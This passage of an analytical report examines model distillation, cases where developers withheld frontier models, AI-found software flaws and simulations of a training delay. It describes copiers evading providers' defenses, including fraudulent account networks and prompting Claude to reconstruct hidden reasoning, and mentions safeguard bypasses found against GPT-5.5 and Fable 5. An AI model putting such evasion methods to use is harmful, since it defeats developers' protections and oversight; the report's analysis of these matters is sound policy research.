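where *p* is the teacher's probability for a token, *q* is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. A developer who has only the text minimizes −log *q* for the one token that the teacher wrote. Averaged over many answers to the same question, the two methods push the student in the same direction, but the text-only method needs far more answers.

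Outsiders trying to copy a model can usually see only the text it produces. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues note in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that companies selling access to a model hide its token probabilities, design and training data. A company making a cheaper version of its own model has access to all three.

A teacher can supply grades and training tasks as well as answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria so the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Developers also use a teacher to write tens of thousands of new tasks for such training. A student that learns from grades on its own attempts isn't limited to repeating what the teacher wrote.

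### From style to reasoning

Early results were discouraging for imitators. Gudibande and colleagues collected ChatGPT's answers from public sources, including about 50,000 conversations users had shared online. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of this material. About 70 crowd workers compared these models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the imitations as equal or better.

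However, the same models did no better on tests of factual knowledge, programming and academic subjects than they had before imitation training, and sometimes did worse. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy structure, but not its knowledge. More imitation data didn't help, though starting from a larger model did. But when the researchers trained a model on 6,000 examples that resembled a single test of factual questions, its score on that test rose sharply and came close to ChatGPT's.

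That exception has since become more important than the main result, because reasoning turned out to be another skill that a student model can copy from fairly few examples. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained six smaller open-weight models on 800,000 samples from R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o and 16.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On graduate-level science questions, though, it scored only 33.8%, compared with 49.9% for GPT-4o and 65.0% for Claude. The small model became good at competition mathematics without gaining the larger models' general knowledge, which is broadly consistent with the 2023 experiments.

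DeepSeek also compared learning from a teacher with learning alone. It trained one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no teacher, and another of the same size on R1's samples, without reinforcement learning.

| Test | Without a teacher | Trained on R1's samples | R1 itself | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% | 78% |
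| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% | 66% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% | 47% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% | 43% |

The last column gives the share of the gap between the self-taught model and R1 that the student closed. A model of this size clearly benefited from having a teacher, and DeepSeek notes that learning without one also took enormous computing power.

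Far fewer samples can be enough. For *s1* (2025), researchers cut a collection of 59,000 samples down to 1,000 and tested how much the samples' quantity, diversity and difficulty mattered. The later paper *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) counts s1 among the projects in which a small sample from models like o1 taught smaller models to reason at length "with competitive performance". Other factors besides the traces contributed to s1's results. The student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, was already a capable model, and the s1 method also appended the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop, which made it reason for longer. The thousand examples probably taught the student to make better use of abilities it already had. If so, a leader can't prevent copying just by limiting how many questions each customer may ask.

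### Going past the teacher

None of DeepSeek's six students matched R1 on any of the paper's five tests. In principle, though, a student can surpass its teacher even by imitation. If the teacher solves a problem in one attempt out of four and the developer keeps only that attempt, the student learns from better work than the teacher usually produces. Reinforcement learning offers more room for improvement because it rewards correct answers whether or not the teacher could have found them. DeepSeek didn't use it on the six students but expected it to improve them substantially.

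DeepSeek had used this method on R1. It first built an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model, with no reasoning examples to copy. This raised the model's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek then returned to the base model and trained it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, after which it scored 59.0%. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%, and further training produced the finished R1, which scored 79.8%. R1 also earned a programming contest rating of 2,029, compared with 1,444 for R1-Zero. DeepSeek describes R1 as inheriting R1-Zero's reasoning abilities, so a model can evidently learn from an earlier one and then surpass it. However, the same company built both models from the same base, which makes this an easier case than copying a competitor's model.

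*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) is more pessimistic about followers that practice without a teacher. The study compared versions of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model using *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100. Reinforcement learning might raise the 5% to 60%, a large improvement on single attempts, but the model could already solve the problem. The study found that reinforcement learning didn't extend the range of problems that the base model could solve given many attempts, whereas training on R1's traces did. This suggests that a teacher provides methods that a student wouldn't discover through practice.

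That may apply mainly to small models. If it were true of every model, followers would depend heavily on their teachers. In DeepSeek's early experiments, reinforcement learning alone did little for models with 7 and 16 billion parameters but worked well on models with 32 billion or more. Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. A company that can build a base model that large probably depends on a teacher much less than the student models in most published experiments did.

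R1-Zero may also have benefited from OpenAI's models, because DeepSeek says that its base model's web training data included many answers written by them. DeepSeek therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small math model released in August 2024, the month before OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models. After reinforcement learning, this model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, while Qwen's instruction-trained version scored 7.9%. So a developer can produce some reasoning ability without any traces from a reasoning model. But a slightly newer model of the same size, trained on R1's samples, scored 55.5%.

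### Defenses against copying

Because reasoning traces are good training material, a developer may hide them and show customers only the answer or a summary. Copiers then try to recover the traces. Anthropic says that DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's traces. A reconstruction may leave out the original's checks and changes of direction. DeepSeek's researchers criticize human-written solutions for leaving out the same things, which they say can keep a model from developing good reasoning strategies. Hiding the traces therefore probably makes copying less effective without preventing it.

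*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, recommends subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. This should work best for tasks such as writing, where a copier can't easily check the results. In mathematics and programming, the copier's usual filtering would remove many of the altered answers. The agencies report that Chinese companies already test the quality of the answers they receive to detect such changes.

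Bans on particular users are hard to enforce. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but resellers get around the restriction with large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the copiers' requests with those of ordinary customers.

Effective defenses against copying would slow followers down immediately, but they would also reduce spillover. A follower that had learned to manage without the leader's outputs would lose nothing through this channel if the leader later slowed down.

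### Accusations and replies

In February 2026, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work, using new methods designed to get past OpenAI's defenses, according to the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said it had traced some accounts to DeepSeek employees, The News reported. Google described an attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

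Anthropic gave the most detailed figures later that month. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, was responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Moonshot's total is about four times the number of samples that DeepSeek used to train its six small models, so it was large enough to affect a model's abilities. DeepSeek's total is less than a fifth of that sample count, but it could still have had a large effect, since the s1 researchers needed only 1,000 examples.

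The White House took up the accusation in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused mostly China-based groups in a memo of using proxy accounts to extract American models' capabilities. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Kratsios also conceded that the copies, which are similar to the originals and sell for less, fall short of them.

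The security agencies went further in September, in an advisory that calls distillation the "critical core" of model development at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The advisory lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly used to train V3 and R1, but the list doesn't explain how R1 learned to reason. GPT-5, for example, came out seven months after R1 and could have contributed only to later versions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came out before R1 but aren't reasoning models, and o1 isn't on the list. DeepSeek may well have copied other skills from the listed models.

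The release dates also limit how much of K3's training could have used Claude Fable 5's outputs. Kratsios said in July that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*), and the advisory repeats the charge. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, and Moonshot launched K3 on July 16, so Fable 5's outputs could have entered only the last six weeks or so of K3's development. That is enough time for a round of fine-tuning, but most of K3's training almost certainly came earlier. Researchers quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, objected that there was no evidence for the claim, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

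Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) covers a different allegation, that Chinese developers forwarded their customers' prompts to Claude and passed off the replies as their own. A service that did this would get worse as soon as it lost access to Claude, but downloaded copies of the same company's models would not, since they contain only what the company trained into them.

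In its paper, DeepSeek only partly denies training on OpenAI's outputs. Yusuf Mahmood told Congress in April that R1 was the product of the first highly publicized distillation attack, and that DeepSeek's paper describes using external data to improve the model. DeepSeek writes that its base model may have learned indirectly from OpenAI's answers on the web, but that it did not deliberately add any such answers in the last phase of pre-training. That statement doesn't cover the later stages of training, where distillation would be most useful.

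AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) is a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. It found that distillation had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 of o1's answers into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to train an Alibaba model. The article also reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials complained at a meeting in July. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments.

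A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer. Anthropic, which supports limits on chip exports to China, argues that Chinese progress doesn't prove those limits have failed, because much of it depends on copying. The Chinese developers would prefer credit for their own engineering. The insiders' view fits the experiments better, since the results of a model trained on another's outputs depend so much on its base model. But counts of accounts and queries don't measure how much weaker the Chinese models would have been without American outputs.

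### If the teacher slows down

Even if the advisory is right that distillation is central, spillover could be low. Spillover depends on how much a follower loses when its teacher is somewhat weaker, which can be far less than it would lose with no teacher. Suppose a follower scores 104 with a teacher at 110, would score 102 with a teacher at 105, and would score 94 on its own. Copying adds ten points to its score, but if the teacher is five points weaker, the follower loses only two, so the spillover is 2/5, or 0.4.

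Followers can also choose which teacher model to copy. The advisory lists versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among Moonshot's sources. If another company sells a model that scores 108 points, the leader's slowdown lowers the best available teacher's score by two points instead of five. The same follower then loses only 0.8 points, and the spillover falls to 0.16.

MiniMax's behavior suggests that followers want to copy the best model available and can switch models quickly. Anthropic released a new Claude model while MiniMax was still collecting training data, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model. If Anthropic had released nothing, MiniMax could presumably have switched to another company's latest model almost as easily, since the resellers offer those too.

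A leader that slows down can withhold improvements it hasn't yet released, but it can't take back what followers have already copied. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team can save the answer to an expensive query and train on it again.

Copying also requires access to the model, so followers can't copy a model that the leader keeps in-house, however fast the leader advances internally. If the leader releases its progress in small steps without slowing down, followers have more to copy than if it saves that progress for one large release. For example, if it releases a ten-point gain as five two-point improvements, followers can start learning from the first one months earlier. Small steps therefore reduce copying only to the extent that they slow the leader down.

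The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. A follower would need something more than distillation, such as large-scale reinforcement learning or a much better base model, to jump well past the leader.

The accusations also concern only Chinese companies. Google and OpenAI are better placed to overtake Anthropic if it slows down, but they have large base models and research programs of their own, and none of this evidence suggests that they depend on Claude's outputs. If one American company slowed down alone, having weaker outputs to copy would probably slow its Chinese followers a little and its American rivals hardly at all. The total effect on rivals could be larger, since they don't learn only from outputs.

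### How to measure spillover

An experiment would have to train the same follower model several times with the same amount of computing, changing only the teacher. One student would learn from the leader's newest model, a second from the leader's older model, and a third from the best model of a different company. A fourth would have no teacher. The spillover from a slowdown by the leader is the difference between the first two students' scores divided by the difference between their teachers' scores. If only the leader slows down, the follower can copy the other company's model instead, so its score need not fall below the third student's.

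Every version should also go through reinforcement learning, because an experiment that stops after imitation, as DeepSeek's did, makes the teacher look more important than it would be to a real competitor. In the version without a teacher, the money saved should go toward more practice or better data. The base model should be large, since small ones seem to depend more on teachers, and its training data should predate the teachers so that it doesn't include their answers from the web. Private tests would be better than public ones.

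The researchers should record time as well as scores. They could keep training the student of the older model until it matched the student of the newer one. If that took two weeks, a leader's restraint would delay such a follower by about two weeks. If the student never caught up, the follower would depend on the leader.

A university could run a small version of the experiment now with two open-weight teacher models, such as R1 and K3, which are 17.6 points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It could also compare training on their text with training on their token probabilities. Only a large developer could afford the full experiment, and the companies accused of distillation may already have much of the data. MiniMax, for instance, could compare what its model learned from Claude before and after the switch.

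## Cases in which one developer held a model back

When a developer holds a model back, rivals may copy it, build an equivalent on their own, hold back their own models or carry on as before. A real case shows the combined result of these responses. The best-known decisions to withhold a model date from 2019, 2022 and April 2026. In June 2026 the US government also forced Anthropic to take its two strongest models off the market for almost three weeks.

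### GPT-2, DALL-E 2 and the first Claude

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version with 124 million. It feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released a 355-million-parameter version in May and a 774-million-parameter version on August 20. Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent graduates of Brown University, published a full-size replica. They had followed OpenAI's published description, and they estimated the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

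The stages did make the public's step smaller. The replica had twice as many parameters as the largest version OpenAI had published by then, and would have had 12 times as many without the intermediate releases. In a survey OpenAI reported, Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, so readers would hardly have noticed the last step.

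OpenAI's restraint also spread for a while. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June 2019 that he had replicated the full GPT-2 model and would publish it, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. But one team that disagreed was enough to undo the effect of this restraint. OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 also didn't make its own next step small. GPT-3, announced in May 2020, had more than 100 times as many parameters.

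OpenAI limited who could use DALL-E 2, a model that makes images from written descriptions, rather than limiting the model's size. In April 2022 it admitted a small group of users, then let in more from a waiting list while it worked on filters against deceptive and abusive images. On August 22 the start-up Stability AI and its academic partners released Stable Diffusion, a broadly comparable model that anyone could download, with a safety filter that users could switch off. OpenAI dropped the waiting list five weeks later.

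People who wanted an image generator without restrictions therefore got a large step all at once. OpenAI's gradual admission of users to DALL-E 2 couldn't divide that step into smaller ones, because it never gave people a better model to download. It probably didn't delay the step either. Stable Diffusion's central method came from a December 2021 paper, months before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. Stable Diffusion did rely on an OpenAI component to interpret text, but OpenAI had already published that component.

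Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30 of that year. In a March 2023 essay on its safety views, Anthropic said that it wanted to avoid speeding up AI progress and to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. It said it was now releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had shrunk.

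Anthropic had in effect waited until its own frontier step would be small. The public still met its first widely used chatbot suddenly, through OpenAI. OpenAI had finished training the underlying model early in 2022, so it was not especially new, and much of the surprise came from offering it in a free product that anyone could use. If Anthropic had released Claude that summer, people might have had a gentler introduction to chatbots, or the commercial race might simply have started a few months earlier.

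### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the most informative case because outsiders measured both it and its nearest rival. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a larger jump in capabilities than most of the company's previous releases brought. For the first time, the company spent 24 hours checking a model's alignment before letting staff use it widely. Staff began using an early version on February 24.

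On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would not offer the model to the general public, mainly because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to look for flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organizations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage. Google, which develops competing models, was also a launch partner, but the terms limited all partners to security work.

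OpenAI only partly followed Anthropic's example. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, written a week after Anthropic's announcement, notes that OpenAI had also decided not to release GPT-5.4-Cyber to the general public. But on April 23, 16 days after the announcement, OpenAI released its new general-purpose model, GPT-5.5, to the general public. In May it opened a partner program for a specialized version, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

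### Whether GPT-5.5 caught up in 16 days

Britain's AISI tested GPT-5.5 on the same hacking tasks as Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 had solved 52.4%. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two attempts out of ten and Mythos Preview in three. AISI's researchers also developed a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards in only six hours. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI could not confirm that the final version worked.

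On these figures, withholding the model delayed such capabilities by about two weeks. The Decoder concluded that Anthropic could perhaps have skipped the extra caution. It also mentioned a less flattering explanation, that the release was slow because Anthropic was short of computing power.

However, AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. It later received a newer version, which Anthropic also gave its partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version completed the network attack in six attempts out of ten, while GPT-5.5 completed it in three. The newer version also completed a simulated attack on industrial equipment in three attempts out of ten, which no model had done before. The shorter tasks had become too easy to separate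 the two models. Even with a tight limit on how much the models could write, Mythos Preview solved AISI's six longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests into a single score and compared the models with the trend since early 2025. The partners' version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The early version of Mythos Preview had been very close to GPT-5.5, and people who called the two models equal were describing that version, which the partners weren't using.

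These estimates roughly indicate the size of the step that the public avoided. On the old trend, models would have reached GPT-5.5's level in late July and Mythos Preview's in early November. Suppose the best public model at the beginning of April was exactly on the trend. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone then, the public frontier in hacking would have advanced by seven months' worth of progress in a day. Because Anthropic waited, GPT-5.5 made about half of that advance first. The intervals are wide enough that it might have made nearly all of the advance, or much less than half.

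The remaining gap also depends on what a user can spend. The security company XBOW found that Mythos Preview detected about 92% of flaws, compared with about 88% for GPT-5.5. But giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money, so a criminal with a limited budget might not have gained much from Mythos Preview.

AISI sees hacking ability as largely a by-product of general progress in programming, reasoning and working independently. If so, a rival will reach the same ability without aiming for it, even if one company withholds its model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted on June 2 that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

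### What reached the public in June

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which is modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers detect and block dangerous security requests.

Fable 5 raised the public frontier on the ECI by only 0.8 points, but the jump was much bigger for programmers. The Next Web's *Fable 5 was beating GPT 5.5 on every major benchmark* reports that Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real software repairs, compared with 58.6% for GPT-5.5. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Fable 5 completed 16.1% of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard, about twice as many as the next-best model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi noticed a "step change", as Fable 5 could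 suddenly help with things that had not been worth asking earlier models to do.

The classifiers kept most of the jump in hacking ability from the public. Comparable skills first became available without enforceable safeguards in November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That gap was near the short end of Anthropic's forecast, though the forecast was about many companies and Moonshot is only one.

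### How defenders used the time

The main argument for the delay was that defenders could repair software before attackers had equally good tools. Anthropic said in a May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

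Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found there as serious. Human reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as serious. By May 22, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic noted that many of the reports were recent but conceded that it was adding to an overloaded system.

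Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck checked the public records in September and reported the results in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Garrity counted 26,153 findings, of which Anthropic's ledger listed 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two numbers. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. The ledger can't include every repair that the project led to, since Mozilla alone fixed more than 202 flaws. But the figures suggest that early totals of serious flaws were too high, and that most of the flaws found in volunteers' software were not fixed.

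A broader measure is the number of flaws that organizations publish in the international CVE register. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counted about 1,500 serious flaws from 21 major software organizations in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview. Epoch AI later revised June's count to about 1,550 and the earlier record from 440 to 490, so June was slightly more than three times the earlier record. July's total was about 2,500, five times that record.

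Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) also has monthly figures for every organization that reports to the register. In 2025 the average was about 1,630 serious flaws a month.

| Month in 2026 | Serious flaws published | Releases that month |
|---|---|---|
| February | 1,905 | Anthropic staff start using Mythos Preview |
| March | 2,926 | |
| April | 2,561 | Mythos Preview for partners, GPT-5.5 for everyone |
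| May | 3,247 | GPT-5.5-Cyber for partners |
| June | 4,125 | Fable 5 for everyone |
| July | 5,421 | GPT-5.6 for everyone |
| August | 7,045 | |
| September | 7,748 | |
| October | 8,492 | |
| November | 7,995 | |

The totals count flaws by publication date. By convention, finders often wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, so they probably found some of July's and August's flaws in the spring. Even so, organizations published fewer serious flaws in April and May together than in August alone. Nine weeks of restricted access let defenders start the work, but most of the disclosures came after Fable 5's release. The rise began in March, before the announcement. Epoch AI notes that people were already using Mythos Preview to find flaws by then, which may have contributed.

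The figures can't establish how much of the increase depended on Mythos Preview. Anthropic's free usage and OpenAI's similar program paid for far more searching, and the publicity made other companies search harder for flaws. Epoch AI found clear evidence that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, but not that it would find many more of them on the same budget. The security company AISLE found that small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program. Defenders could probably have done much of the searching with models already on sale, and the skill Anthropic kept off the market, exploiting flaws, was the one most useful to attackers.

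So far, attackers don't seem to have favored flaws found with AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that attackers exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws in the first half of 2026, about the usual rate. That count covers flaws already in the register and ends before most of the year's disclosures.

Anthropic's choice of partners determined whose software came first. Schneier on Security objected that about 50 companies could not replace the knowledge of the whole research community, and that specialists in fields such as medical devices and industrial control systems had no access. Eight weeks later, in June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations, including some in power, water and healthcare. This addressed the complaint about who had access, but not the objection that a private company had made the choice at all.

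### The June 2026 withdrawal

The US government intervened three days after Fable 5 went on sale. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived on June 12 and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

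The government issued the order because Amazon researchers had reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the method exposed nothing dangerous, because several weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic nevertheless trained a stricter classifier. The government lifted the order on June 30, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on July 1, after 19 days without it. More than 100 American companies and agencies had regained access to Mythos 5 the week before, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

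No rival released a stronger model during those days. GPT-5.5 became the best publicly available model only because Fable 5 was gone. OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 series was nearly ready. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI began with a preview for a small group of partners on June 26, at the government's request, and called the arrangement voluntary. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) dates the broad release to July 9. Google had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, but Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) reports that it slipped to July.

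This case is weak evidence about how rivals respond. In 19 days, a competitor can release a finished model early but can't train a new one, and the government was restraining OpenAI at the same time. OpenAI also had no large capability step ready. Its strongest GPT-5.6 model, Sol, scores about 161 points on the ECI, roughly the same as GPT-5.5 Pro. The public frontier fell by 0.8 points in June and rose by the same amount in July, so Fable 5's customers went through the same capability increase twice.

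The government's request affected OpenAI's general release more visibly than Anthropic's example had. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone 16 days after Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview, but when officials asked, it gave GPT-5.6 to selected partners 13 days before the public. Anthropic may have contributed to this indirectly. It had publicized the danger and spent weeks advising officials on an executive order about testing new models before release. If so, Anthropic's restraint influenced OpenAI through the government, though it changed only the release date. The Center for AI Safety notes that OpenAI didn't want such government access to become the long-term default.

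### How far the cases generalize

The next table counts days from the developer's announcement, except for Claude, which Anthropic did not announce when it trained it.

| Model held back | Nearest release by another developer | Time until that release | Time until the developer's own general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (full size) | Brown graduates' replica | 189 days | 264 days |
| DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion | 138 days | 175 days |
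| Claude (2022) | ChatGPT | six to nine months | about a year |
| Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5, somewhat weaker | 16 days | 63 days, as Fable 5 |
| Mythos Preview | Kimi K3.1 Pro, downloadable | 211 days | 63 days, as Fable 5 |

Outsiders released rough equivalents of GPT-2, DALL-E 2 and the first Claude before the original developers gave everyone access. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic itself was the first to give the public access, unless GPT-5.5 counts as an equivalent, and it still kept the most dangerous skill behind safeguards. A few months seems a reasonable guess for how long one company can keep a capability from the public by withholding a model. The outsiders ranged from two graduates to a leading company, so high training costs didn't always stop them.

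These cases are a small sample, and people remember them because they caused an argument. If a company quietly shelved a model and nobody matched it for two years, the case would probably be missing from the record, which would make rivals look faster than they usually are. But developers announce that they are holding back when they believe they are unusually far ahead, which should make rivals look slower. It isn't clear which bias is larger.

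A bigger limitation is that in every case the developer, OpenAI or Anthropic, had already trained the model, so holding it back affected who could use it but didn't make the developer's own step smaller. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview or its successors to help build later models for 15 weeks before the public got Fable 5. Withholding a finished model also costs a developer less than never training it, because the developer loses sales only until it releases the model, which it can do as soon as a rival threatens to take its customers.

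A company that limited its training would have no stronger model in reserve, so rivals would worry less about a sudden response and its customers would have more reason to leave. None of these cases shows how rivals behave in that situation. Anthropic's decision in late 2026 to delay its next model is a closer match because it postpones training as well as release, but rivals have had only days to react.

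## Simulations of a delay by one company

Amodei announced Anthropic's delay only on November 30, 2026, so forecasters have had to estimate its effect with a simulation.

The first of Anthropic's two measures was to postpone the *pretraining* of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. Smaller-scale research continued. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it has not made satisfactory progress on safety by January.

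The second measure is the 14-day waiting period, which begins when Anthropic finishes training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". The restriction covers only research meant to make future models more capable, so Anthropic can still use the new model for safety research. Anthropic calls the waiting period an experiment. Amodei would like the law to impose a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, on every company.

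Outsiders can't easily tell how much the first measure changed Anthropic's plans. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter said that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to safety. That could slow the company more than the delay.

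### How the simulation works

The AI Futures Project uses a computer simulation, the AI Futures Model, to forecast how quickly AI will take over AI research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) describes an earlier version. The model's main inputs are the computing power and human staff of one leading AI project. The leading project uses them to find better training methods, which raise its effective compute. More effective compute produces more capable AI, which then speeds up the research by writing code faster and by improving at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

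This feedback slows down because experiments need chips, so faster programming eventually helps very little, and because good ideas get harder to find. The December 2025 version includes a test of how strong the feedback is once AI does all the research, assuming that better taste is the only source of improvement. With median settings, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last.

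The first milestone the forecasters track is full automation of programming. They estimate its date by extending the trend in METR's time horizons and guessing how long a horizon an automated programmer would need. The next is a *superhuman AI researcher*, which can do all AI research as well as the best human researchers. A *top-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and could automate nearly all white-collar work. Superintelligence is far better than any human. The forecasters say their method for converting research skill into general ability is very rough.

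The forecasters run the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, some based on data and some on intuition. They compare two versions of the same future, one with a delay and one without, so an error that shifts both by three years need not change the difference between them much. A result measured in days may therefore be reasonable, even though the December 2025 revision moved their median date for automated programming by about three to five years.

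The earlier version simulated only the leading project. The newer tool can include others, and one published example includes a Chinese entry alongside a leading American lab. The published medians are still only arrival dates, not estimates of whether OpenAI or Google would speed up in response to a slowdown by Anthropic.

### The results

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week pretraining delay moves the arrival of dangerous capabilities back by a median of two or three days. The waiting periods have larger effects, provided that developers keep them up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research:

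| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

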